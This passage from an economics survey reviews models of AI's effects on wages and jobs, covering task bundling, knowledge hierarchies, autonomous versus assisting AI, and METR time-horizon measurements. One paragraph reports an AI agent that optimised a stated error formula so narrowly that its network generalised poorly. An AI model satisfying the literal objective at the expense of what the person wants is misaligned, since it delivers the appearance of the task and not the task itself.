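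where $V$ is the labour that checks AI's work, $M$ is manual labour, $K$ is capital and the θs are weights. This is a CES function with σ below one, like those in most of the earlier models.

In the model, a firm's chains and jobs fix how much manual work and checking each product needs, so the firm cannot replace manual work with checking. But firms differ in how well they can use the same AI, and those that use it poorly need more checks per product. If the wage for checking falls, these firms can afford to produce. The economy then uses more checking per unit of output, even though no firm has changed its methods.

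The total has exactly the CES form only if output is distributed across firms in one particular way. Demirer and colleagues find that distribution by starting with the CES function and working backwards. They can do this for any σ below one, so their result shows that chains are compatible with a CES economy, but it doesn't show that real firms produce one or what its σ would be.

Firms must also choose their chains and jobs before they learn how well AI works for them, so they all choose the same arrangement. Manual labour per unit of output is then the same at every wage. The amount of capital is also fixed, and its place in the formula is an assumption. The paper therefore says that the function holds only along a narrow path of input combinations. The function can describe how the demand for checking responds to wages, but it does not support results about the effects of capital growth,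 which determined where wages ended up in many of the earlier models.

The sequence of steps affects the weights in this aggregation, but very different workflows can produce the same weights, so nobody could recover the sequence from national statistics. The weights also change when firms reorganise. In the example with one hard and one easy step, total time hardly changes at the moment the firm forms a chain, but 6 minutes of manual work disappear and checking rises from about 4 minutes to 10. Firms with the same workflow would make this switch together, but if workflows differ, firms switch at different times and the economy changes more smoothly than any one firm does.

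Once firms have chosen their chains, the standard wage formula can still use the automated share, Φ. But a list of what AI can do is no longer enough to determine Φ, which also depends on the order of the steps. In the four-step example, one step in four runs without a human check when the easy steps are together, and none does when they alternate. If those four steps were all the work in the economy, and there were ten units of capital per worker, the wage would be 1.74 when the easy steps are together and 1 when they alternate.

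## What happens to pay when jobs are bundles of tasks?

In the standard model, an hour of human work earns the same whatever the task. If chasing late payers paid better than matching bank statements, workers would switch until it didn't, so each task has one price across the economy. This assumes that people can sell their work one task at a time. Most employers instead hire a person for a whole job, which includes some tasks she does badly along with the ones she does well.

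Autor (2026), in lecture slides called *LAIbor Economics*, points out that bundling tasks into jobs makes no difference in models with tiny tasks and one type of labour. It matters when people are good at different things, and matters more when the same task plays different roles in different jobs.

### One task, two prices

Suppose a law firm has two lawyers. In an hour, one can get through four documents or one client query, and the other can get through one document or four queries. Each handles her own cases, and her output is the square root of the product of documents and queries. Both do best to split their time equally, which gives each an output of 1 an hour. If they could trade tasks, so that each did only what she was good at, their combined output would be 4 an hour instead of 2.

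Because the two lawyers can't trade tasks, the same task has a different price for each of them. One more answered query adds four times as much to the document specialist's output as to her colleague's, because she answers so few. In a market for single tasks, the firm would move queries from one lawyer to the other until that gap closed.

Now suppose a machine takes over the document work and both lawyers spend all their time on clients. Leaving aside any change that affects both equally, the document specialist's pay halves and her colleague's doubles, although they earned the same before and have the same job and the same exposure to automation.

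### What a job does with a worker's skills

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build this into a model of the whole labour market. Each occupation combines its tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function with its own weights. A firm hires one worker per job and rents machines for the automated tasks. The worker can divide her time freely, and the best division gives each task a share of her time equal to its weight among the human tasks. Apart from random shocks, the logarithm of her wage is

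$$w_{i,o}=\mu_o+\sum_\tau A_{o,\tau}\,s_{i,\tau}$$

where $s_{i,\tau}$ is the logarithm of worker $i$'s skill at task τ, $A_{o,\tau}$ is that task's share of working time in occupation $o$, and $\mu_o$ is common to everyone in the occupation. Being 10 per cent better at documents raises pay by about 5 per cent in a job that is half documents, but by only 1 per cent in a job that is a tenth documents.

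When machines take over a task, the others expand in proportion. In an example from a later version of the paper, by Freund and Mann (2026), a job's time shares go from 20, 40, 10 and 30 per cent to 0, 50, 12.5 and 37.5. If τ* is the automated task and $A'$ the new time shares, the worker's log wage changes by

$$\Delta w_{i,o}=\Delta\mu_o+A_{o,\tau^*}\left(\sum_{\tau\neq\tau^*}A'_{o,\tau}\,s_{i,\tau}-s_{i,\tau^*}\right)$$

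The term $\Delta\mu_o$ contains the productivity and displacement effects of the standard model. Freund and Mann call the rest job transformation. It depends on how much time the automated task used to take and on how much better the worker is at the remaining tasks than at the one she lost. For the document specialist, job transformation is ½(ln 1 − ln 4) = −0.69, which halves her pay.

If every job contained only one human task, there would be no job transformation, and everyone who stayed in an occupation would see the same change in pay. Different pay changes among people who stay in the same occupation are therefore evidence of bundling. A model with separable tasks and several types of worker also produces different pay changes across occupations, so that pattern isn't evidence of bundling.

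### Inferring skills that nobody has measured

To use the formula, we need to know how good each worker is at each task. Freund and Mann infer this from people's pay and choice of job. Their example is a worker who has been both a software engineer and an economist. Suppose software engineering is all coding, economics is half coding and half writing, and she earned 20 per cent more than a typical person would as a software engineer but only 5 per cent more as an economist. Her coding is then 20 per cent better than typical, and her writing about 8 per cent worse. If someone has only ever been an economist, her coding probably isn't good enough to make software engineering the better choice.

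They apply this reasoning statistically to an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. They group about 19,000 O*NET task statements into 38 categories, such as providing customer service and performing physical labour. To estimate the share of time spent on each category, they had a language model write diaries for each occupation and checked these against diaries from real workers. A single category takes up more than half the time in only 2 per cent of occupations. That figure depends on the number of categories, since with five instead of 38, many more jobs would seem to consist mainly of one task.

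The estimated model reproduces some patterns that it wasn't fitted to, including the growing reward for social skills after 2000. Its most doubtful assumption is probably that workers' skills never change. A lawyer who spends twice as long with clients should get better at working with them, so losses may not last as long as the model predicts.

### Who gains from language models, and who loses

In Freund and Mann's scenario, language models automate part of each category, equal to the share of its detailed tasks rated fully automatable in the 2023 exposure scores. The most affected categories involve processing information. Freund and Mann set the machines' productivity just high enough for every occupation to adopt them. They calculate what would follow from that much automation and don't predict whether or when it will happen.

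The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. Workers who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information lose the most. They leave for their next-best occupation and earn less there. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into office jobs after automation, having previously stayed out because they were bad at the tasks machines now do.

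In the 2026 version, prices adjust and some results change. Freund and Mann now find that moderate exposure raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it. The biggest losses, like the biggest gains, go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. The losers stay because the other jobs they could take use the same skills, so pay falls there too. In both versions, people lose if they specialised in what the machine does, but the versions differ on whether those people can reduce their losses by changing occupation.

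In the scenario, the rewards for social skills and skilled manual work rise, while the reward for analytical skills falls. Low earners gain slightly more because high earners tend to have more analytical skill. The average change at every point of the wage distribution is between a loss of 1 per cent and a gain of 3 per cent, but differences between individuals are much larger.

The standard model also predicts that a little automation helps workers and a lot harms them, but because labour becomes less scarce. In Freund and Mann's model, a little automation lets people concentrate on what they do best, and a lot takes that work away. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking at the spread of outcomes within an occupation, but not by comparing average pay across occupations.

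### Weak bundles and strong bundles

In Freund and Mann's model, a machine can take a task out of a job at no cost beyond the machine's rent. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, study what happens when removing a task is costly. In their model of a two-task job, AI can either assist with one task within the job or do that task alone and leave the other to a person. They call a bundle weak when separating the tasks costs little and strong when it costs a lot.

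Suppose a service takes an hour of routine work and an hour of difficult work, each paid at £30 an hour. AI can do the routine part alone for £5, but a software company charges for each hand-over between the AI and the worker. For the same £5, AI can instead assist the worker and halve the time she spends on the routine part.

| Arrangement | Human hours | Total cost | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
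| No AI | 2 | £60 | 100% |
| AI assists within the job | 1.5 | £50 | 90% |
| AI does the routine part, hand-over costs £5 | 1 | £40 | 75% |
| AI does the routine part, hand-over costs £20 | 1 | £55 | 55% |

The firm splits the job only if a hand-over costs less than £15, although the AI is equally capable either way.

When the bundle is weak, AI takes over the routine part and the job becomes narrower. Garicano and colleagues find that machines then replace workers, as usual, if demand for the product is inelastic enough, meaning lower prices don't attract many more customers. In the example, the firm needs half as many hours per service, so employment falls unless sales double. When the bundle is strong, the worker keeps the whole job and most of the revenue.

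Bundling protects the number of jobs less than it protects the worker's share. Even when AI only assists, each service takes a quarter less time, so sales have to rise by a third to keep everybody employed. Real AI assistants both save time and improve the service. If AI only improved the service, nobody would have to lose their job, which is closer to how Garicano and colleagues describe a strong bundle.

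How hourly pay changes depends on who can do the work that remains. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano argued that the real threat to workers is unbundling, because it leaves "shells" of jobs that many more people can do. But if the remaining work is the hardest part of the job, pay can rise, as it did for the accounting clerks in Autor and Thompson's study of expertise.

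### What holds a bundle together

Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay in which Garicano sets out the argument for general readers, lists three things that make a bundle strong:

- Nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may turn into a difficult one about the customer's account. Wu visited a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying, and a manager thought that switching between AI and people would cost too much.
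- Doing one task makes a worker better at another, as in Trammell's workflows. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- When several contributors make one product, it is hard to tell who caused a failure. Banks and regulators want a person who is answerable for it.

The essay compares accountants with the clerks who keep the books. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680. Official projections show their number growing by 5 per cent by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falling by 6 per cent. Garicano explains the difference by saying that recording transactions is a weak bundle, while an accountant also interprets the law for a particular client and signs the audit.

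Employment of travel agents is more than 60 per cent below its dot-com-era peak, because booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of the job. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, as the remaining agents moved into planning expensive trips.

Both cases can be explained without bundles. If the worst-paid travel agents left first, average earnings would have risen even if nobody got a raise. A separable model in which some tasks need expertise also predicts fewer, better-paid agents once machines do the simple work. The theory would be more useful if somebody measured the cost of separation in advance, because it is easy to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. Garicano said in his talk that there isn't yet good research on which bundles will last.

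Bundles may also protect some workers and harm others. In Gans's model of how firms redraw jobs, a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a senior lawyer might draft with AI and keep her job intact, but no longer need a junior.

Pay may also fall because of how employers motivate workers. In a model by Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), some good jobs pay more than workers could get elsewhere, and AI can erode that premium by changing incentives and job design. Workers who are free to adopt AI may do so even when it eventually leaves both them and their employer worse off.

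### The argument of *Messy Jobs*

Garicano, Li and Wu extend the theory in *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach*, a book launched in June 2026. A central idea is the autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can do a piece of work with nobody in charge. Cruise control is below the threshold for driving, so it helps drivers, while a self-driving car is above it and replaces them. The threshold is higher for messier work, which mixes many tasks or depends on relationships.

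Garicano divides jobs into three tiers. Jobs made of clean tasks that are easy to check cross the threshold quickly, and the price of the work collapses, but he expects only a few per cent of jobs to be like this. Most careers are strong bundles in what he calls the "messy middle". The remaining jobs, a double-digit percentage, depend on authority and relationships. For example, a construction contract doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so somebody has to decide. People accept the decision partly because they can blame, sue or dismiss whoever made it.

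Garicano concludes that AI won't cause mass unemployment in rich countries, though labour's share of income may fall. This depends on AI not reaching the threshold in most jobs, and parts of the barrier could change. He accepts that AI could in principle acquire legal standing if institutions were built for it. Hand-overs could also become much easier if AI agents keep their own records of a case and call a person when one is needed. His argument that authority needs someone who can be held responsible is stronger, but one accountable person may be able to sign off work that used to take fifty people.

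### How easily can workers shift their effort?

Whether workers with bundled jobs gain from automation also depends on what they can do with the time it frees. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, describe a worker by all the mixes of tasks she could complete in a day. In their model, AI produces tasks in fixed proportions but takes some of her time to supervise. She uses it if that raises her output, which depends on the shadow price of each task, or how much her output would grow if she could do slightly more of that task.

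Both lawyers in the earlier example spend half their time on documents. The document specialist gains from an AI drafting tool only if it produces more than four documents per hour of supervision, while her colleague gains if it produces more than one. So the time a person spends on a task doesn't reliably predict whether she will want a machine to do it.

Koren and colleagues consider workers between two extremes, which is where they think most knowledge work falls. At one extreme, a perfectly flexible worker can turn an hour of any task into an hour of any other, and her shadow prices depend only on her skills. At the other, a rigid specialist does her tasks in fixed proportions, so her shadow prices depend on what the job requires.

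Suppose the drafting tool produces eight documents per hour of supervision. If the document specialist is flexible, she stops drafting, supervises for half her time and spends the other half on clients as before. Her output rises by 41 per cent. If she is rigid, every hour of her own work still yields two documents and half a query. Her output is then highest when she supervises for a third of her time, which reduces her client work by a third and raises her output by 15 per cent.

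The models can be arranged by where a worker's freed time can go:

| Model | Where freed time can go | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | any human task in the economy | all workers equally |
| Freund and Mann | the rest of her job, or another whole job | people who are good at what remains |
| Koren and colleagues, rigid specialist | only more of the same mix, or supervision | people whose job needs more of what the tool produces |

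Freund and Mann assume that workers can easily shift time between the tasks in a job. If real workers are less flexible, less time would move to the remaining tasks, so both the gains and the losses from job transformation should be smaller than they estimate. Koren and colleagues don't model wages, so their results concern output and the use of AI.

### Average and concentrated exposure

Joshua Gans points out in the essay for EIG that two jobs can have the same average exposure when AI threatens one task in the first and a little of every task in the second. The worker in the first job can move to tasks where machines don't compete with her, but the worker in the second has no such tasks to move to.

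Menaka Hampole and co-authors tested this in 2025 with résumés and job adverts from American firms, measuring each firm's exposure to AI between 2010 and 2023. Demand for labour fell as a job's average exposure rose. Among jobs with the same average exposure, demand was higher when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Within the same occupation, firm and year, a one-standard-deviation rise in a task's exposure reduced relative demand for the related skills by 2 per cent. Overall employment changed little, because firms that used AI also grew.

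The 2 per cent is ordinary displacement, which the separable model also explains, but the effect of concentration is harder for that model to explain. If workers can move to any task in the economy, it shouldn't matter whether the safe tasks are in their own job. But this evidence supports only part of Freund and Mann's theory. As they note, workers in Hampole and co-authors' model start out identical, so the result concerns shifting effort, not differences in what workers are good at. The data also come mostly from before ChatGPT, and entirely from before AI agents were in wide use.

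### Freelancers and employees

If bundling tasks into jobs protects workers, AI should harm them more where clients buy tasks one at a time. Freelance platforms come closest to this. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in 2024 that freelancers in the categories more exposed to AI got about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned about 5 per cent less in the months after ChatGPT appeared.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared the work clients post on the platform Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. The researchers work for Upwork and OpenAI, which both have an interest in the findings. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing, which people often do with ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Postings for video and animation, which are less common in ChatGPT, grew by about a third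 relative to the marketplace. Of 63 categories, 43 either lost share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gained share where it was low. The other 20 went the opposite way, so substitution explains only part of the change.

Freelance work turns out to be bundled too. The average posting asks for about three kinds of task, whether or not it involves AI. Chin and colleagues compared AI-related postings, which ask for AI skills or tools or for someone to improve AI output, with other postings in the same category and month:

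| Measure | AI-related postings compared with others |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | 52% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days, hourly contracts | 41% higher |
| Hourly rate offered | 1.5% higher |

Clients bought more hours at almost the same hourly price. The separable model would predict this, since freelancers who can move freely between tasks should compete away any premium. This result would be harder to reconcile with a large premium for people who keep a valuable bundle of tasks together. However, the rates are those clients offered, which may differ from what they paid.

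The mix of tasks does suggest that clients are changing which tasks they combine in a project. On average, 8.4 per cent of the task pairs in AI-related postings had rarely been requested together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings. Nearly all of these pairs combined tasks that were each common before. The most frequent type paired an AI task with a traditional one, such as AI video generation with editing, so this isn't evidence that AI has rearranged traditional work in general. The postings run to the end of 2025, when few clients could hand a whole project to an agent.

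Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiu and co-authors in which the more exposed freelancers moved to other fields and bid for more valuable contracts, although skills specific to their old field held some of them back. The assumption that workers can move freely between tasks is therefore a fair first approximation on these platforms.

For ordinary employees, the evidence is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records. Their 2025 results ruled out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours of more than 1 per cent. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, cites a study of American payroll data by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found worse results for young workers. In the study's August 2025 version, employment of 22- to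 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while pay had barely changed.

Freelancers, who sell tasks singly, lost income while Danish employees did not, which fits the bundle theory, but the difference may have other causes. The studies cover different countries and occupations, and they compare different groups. The Danish workers also reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time, which would change pay little even under the separable model. Employment contracts could also delay any effect on pay, whereas a client can stop posting jobs immediately.

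The fall in employment among young Americans fits Garicano's theory if junior jobs contain more clean, checkable tasks and less responsibility. It fits a separable model equally well if juniors and seniors do different tasks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare junior jobs that have the same exposed tasks but differ in how hard those tasks are to split from the rest of the job.

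The problem Gans raised about firms redrawing jobs also affects any such comparison, and it can even give the estimated effect of exposure on pay the wrong sign. Suppose exposed firms split off routine work and leave specialists doing only what they are best at. The specialists' pay rises because their jobs have changed, but the increase would appear in the regression as an effect of exposure itself.

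All of these employment and pay data come from a period when AI mostly assisted people whose jobs still included the same bundle of tasks. They are a reasonable test of what happens below Garicano's autonomy threshold, but they provide little evidence about pay once agents can take a task out of a job and complete it on their own.

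## What if a problem must be solved whole?

In the standard task model, the amount of a task that gets done is the sum of everyone's work on it, so two bookkeepers can replace one who reconciles accounts twice as fast as either of them. But suppose the accounts don't balance because somebody misapplied a foreign tax rule that neither of the slower bookkeepers knows. Then the two of them together can't solve the problem any more than one could alone, and they produce nothing, whereas Kremer's mediocre chefs at least produce a mediocre meal.

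### Passing problems up

Luis Garicano built a theory of firms on this idea in 2000, long before his work on bundles. In his knowledge hierarchies, a worker solves the problems she can and passes the harder ones to someone who knows more, which takes up that expert's time.

Suppose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a person with knowledge $z$ can solve every problem up to difficulty $z$. Someone with $z=0.6$ then solves 60 per cent of the problems she meets. Each worker takes on one problem per period, and each question costs the expert 0.2 of a period, whether or not she knows the answer. If one expert supports $n$ workers, they bring her $n(1-z)$ questions, and her time runs out when

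$$0.2\times n\times(1-0.6)=1$$

So she can support 12.5 workers. If she can solve everything, the team solves 12.5 problems per period. Without her help the workers would solve 7.5, and she would solve one more on her own. Replacing her with two more people with knowledge of 0.6 would bring the total to only 8.7, because none of them could answer the others' questions.

In such a team, more knowledgeable workers ask the expert fewer questions, so she can support more of them. At $z=0.8$ she could support 25. Their knowledge doesn't raise the share of their problems that gets solved, since the expert solves whatever they can't.

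The hierarchy makes sense only if nobody can tell in advance how hard a problem is. Otherwise the firm would send each problem straight to the right person. The hierarchy saves the expert from routine work. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who said, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

*Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) lets people differ in skill, so the theory also predicts who becomes an expert and what everyone earns. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* used 1992 census data on thousands of American law offices and found patterns consistent with this kind of model.

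### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this model. It assumes that every AI agent can solve the same share of problems, and that there is more than enough computing power to give everyone agents to work with. *Autonomous* AI can take on problems itself and also answer questions. *Non-autonomous* AI can only answer questions, either because its abilities are limited or because the law requires a person to do the work.

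To see who gains, suppose people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a question still takes 0.2 of a period. Solving the model's equations for this case gives the following pay, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

| Problems a person can solve | No AI | AI solves 60% and can work alone | AI solves 95% and can work alone | AI solves 95% and can only assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
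| none | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 1.25 | 4.38 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| all | 1.86 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.22 |
| *average person* | 0.87 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Without AI, the most knowledgeable tenth of people are experts and the rest are workers. Even a worker who can't solve any problems herself earns 0.71, because she takes on problems and carries out the expert's solutions.

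If the model also includes autonomous AI that solves 60 per cent of problems, an agent costs 0.6 to rent, which is what it would produce by itself. An expert who can solve everything can supervise 12.5 agents, so she sells 12.5 solutions, pays 7.5 in rent and keeps 5. Other experts also switch to supervising AI, which leaves human workers with less knowledgeable help. The least knowledgeable worker used to ask somebody who could solve 90 per cent of problems, and now asks somebody who can solve 61 per cent. About two-thirds of people are worse off, although average pay rises by more than half.

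If the same AI can only assist, nobody uses it because its advice is worse than what workers already get from human experts. Pay therefore stays as it was in the first column. Whether AI can work alone matters as much here as how much it can solve.

An AI that can solve 95 per cent of problems serves as a cheap expert. If it is autonomous, the least knowledgeable people gain a little from its advice, but human experts at about its level lose their premium. If it can only assist, its advice is free because the AI has no other use. Everyone who can solve up to about 78 per cent of problems then earns 0.95, and the best experts lose a third of their pay because fewer workers need them.

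Ide and Talamàs prove that most of this pattern holds for any spread of knowledge, provided that questions don't take too much of an expert's time. The least knowledgeable people do best when AI only assists, the most knowledgeable do best when it is autonomous, and total output is higher when it is autonomous. A rule that keeps a person in charge of every case would therefore reduce both inequality and total output. The least knowledgeable gain from autonomous AI only if it solves enough problems, about 89 per cent in this example.

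The top expert's pay is the same in both autonomous columns because she answers five questions per period in each and keeps the full value of every answer. Her pay would still be 5 if AI could solve 99 per cent of problems, when she would supervise 500 agents. If AI could solve every problem, her pay would fall to 1, the same as an agent's rent. The task model predicts a similar sudden drop when machines take over the last human tasks, but here very few people earn the high pay before the drop.

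Average pay falls from 1.35 to 0.94 as AI improves because better AI supplies more of the knowledge that people would otherwise provide. AI that can solve very little is still useful for taking on problems and carrying out solutions, while people supply the knowledge. The model probably exaggerates the value of weak AI, because it assumes that the only loss from the AI's failures is the time of the expert who answers its questions.

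Real AI systems are somewhere between the two types. Several experiments, including one in customer support, found that AI assistants helped the least skilled workers most, but Ide and Talamàs point out that these results may not carry over to AI that works alone. They also cite a study by Berger and colleagues, which found that job adverts for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT's release while adverts for executives rose. The model predicts this pattern for basic autonomous AI, but interest rates were also rising at the time, and firms often cut junior hiring first when they expect a downturn.

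The same AI can also have different effects in different countries, because becoming an expert takes more knowledge where people know more or communicate more easily. AI that counts as basic in a rich country, and pushes people out of routine work there, may count as advanced in a poorer country and push people into routine work.

### Why the wage results differ from the task model's

If machines can do 60 per cent of the work by themselves, the effect on wages depends on the model. In the task economy, with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.5, everyone's wage rises from 1 to 4.16. In the hierarchy, about two-thirds of people take a pay cut, many by about 30 per cent.

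Much of the difference arises because every product in the task economy needs all the tasks. Once machines do some of them cheaply, the human work on the others becomes scarce and pays well. In the hierarchy, each problem is a separate product, and solving more easy problems doesn't make the hard ones more valuable. If we made tasks perfect substitutes in Korinek and Suh's model, the bottlenecks would disappear there too, and automation would leave the wage at 1.

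The models also differ in what people can do when a machine takes over their work. A worker in the task economy moves to the remaining tasks and is as productive there as anyone else. In the hierarchy, a person who can solve 60 per cent of problems can't move on to the other 40 per cent, however much time she has. She competes with AI that can solve exactly what she can, so she earns 0.60, the rent of an agent.

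These results depend on the hierarchy as well as on differences in ability. Abilities also differ in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, but there automating the easy tasks raises the pay of workers who keep some expert tasks. In the hierarchy, a worker's output also depends on whom she can ask for help, so AI can lower her pay without doing any of her work, by giving the experts she relies on something better to do.

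The task model also can't represent AI that only assists. A machine that can't finish any task alone adds nothing to the automated share, Φ, so an assistant that solves 95 per cent of problems has no effect in the model. In the hierarchy, the same assistant raises the pay of the least knowledgeable workers by a third. Economists could treat it as a technology that makes labour more productive, as the older models did, but they would need a different productivity change for each worker, including losses for some experts.

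Ide and Talamàs also assume that there are always more problems than people and AI agents together can take on, so everyone who wants work can find it. In an extension where computing power outgrows the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The assumption that problems are always plentiful probably protects workers in their main model as much as plentiful capital does in the task model.

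### Is AI still limited to pieces of problems?

If AI could do only pieces of problems, it would be closer to the assistant than to the autonomous agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most widely used measure of how long a piece of work AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts.

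In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year. Forecasters inside the field have underestimated this growth. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

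A task that takes a person 27 hours is usually more than a piece of a problem, but it may take that long because it is hard or because there is a lot of it, and these cases are very different in the hierarchy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty for long tasks, at least on average.

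Failed attempts are a bigger problem for the measure. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task, and uses an estimate where nobody did. But someone who can't solve a problem at all has no completion time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the recorded times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so we should trust the speed of improvement more than the level.

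AI does worse when the work includes deciding what a good answer would be. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a small research project, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Research as a whole shows a similar contrast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, as Newsroom America reported. We would expect a doubling if AI did half of the work instantly and none of the rest. This effect is huge for a whole research programme, but modest for models that can do days of programming on their own. The estimate is uncertain because much of the evidence had several plausible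 interpretations. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

AI can often solve a whole problem once someone has stated it precisely. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave a single AI agent open problems from public collections, such as finding the cheapest schedule that meets a long list of constraints. In a prompt of a few sentences, Rybin told the agent to design its own algorithms. With about 30 minutes per problem on average, the agent outperformed all the software people had designed for such work and fully solved all ten problems in one category.

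Another of Rybin's experiments shows that a precisely stated problem can omit part of what a person wants. The agent had to minimise a formula for the errors of an image-recognition network on a fixed set of images. After training, the network classified all of those images correctly but only 70 per cent of new ones, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained in the usual way. The agent made good progress on the problem as stated, but a person who wanted a useful network would have needed to state a different problem.

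Research on algorithms offers a harder test. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. For decades, no one knew whether a method without randomness could be as fast. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) settled the question in November by presenting an equally fast algorithm that uses no randomness.

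In a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their account of who did what. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the result. So AI did the part that experts had failed to do for decades, leaving them the work that in most research comes after the hard part. In the hierarchy's terms, they passed a problem up to the AI, which solved it.

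Some of the remaining human work, such as checking proofs, may soon be automated too. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month on a related problem, came with files that let the proof-checking program Lean verify its results. Simplifying and explaining proofs is harder to leave to such a program because it depends on what readers find clear.

We can't tell from one success how often AI fails at problems like this, because researchers rarely publish papers about attempts that got nowhere. But that success does show that AI can do more than pieces of a problem. As of the end of 2026, AI can solve many hard problems whole if they come with a clear statement and a way to check the answer. It is much less reliable when finding those is part of the problem. Most people's work contains both kinds of problem, in proportions that nobody has measured.

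### Calling a whole problem one large task

A defender of the task model can accept all of this and define each task as a whole problem, such as "find a faster spanning-tree algorithm" or "settle this customer's complaint". Machines either can or can't do each task, and Φ becomes the share of whole problems that they can solve. An economy has so many problems that each one is still tiny, so they can still be treated as a continuum. Korinek and Suh already order tasks by complexity and let machines do everything below a threshold, which is very close to the hierarchy's line of difficulty.

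The reply works, but it makes the model less simple. The model can no longer use the sum $y(i)=k(i)+\ell(i)$, which counts all labour the same, because if task $i$ is a whole problem, $\ell(i)$ can include only people who are able to solve it. The single wage then becomes a different wage for each level of knowledge, and the formula depends on the number of people at each level as well as on Φ.

Relabelling also assumes that firms know which task they are looking at. In the standard model, firms send easy complaints to machines and hard ones to people without spending anything on sorting them. If easy and hard complaints look the same until somebody has tried to settle them, each failed attempt takes time, and the cost of settling a hard one depends on who tried it first. The tasks are then no longer separable, because the expert's productivity depends on how well someone else did their job.

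The expert's work is also hard to fit into one large task. If one person must solve each hard problem from beginning to end, an expert finishes one per period. In the hierarchy she unblocks five, because other people or AI agents do everything except the part that only she knows. We could represent this by splitting the problem into "take it on" and "answer the question", but that would divide the problem into pieces again, and these pieces, unlike the earlier ones, would depend on each other.

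Measurement may be the largest practical difficulty. Databases such as O*NET list pieces of work, but no survey lists whole problems or measures how much each one matters. The share of pieces that AI can do may be far higher than the share of whole problems, as with atoms and O*NET tasks. Counting pieces can also understate what AI can do. An agent that invents its own algorithm may skip the steps people would take, so researchers who assess AI on those steps could conclude that it can't do a job it already does.

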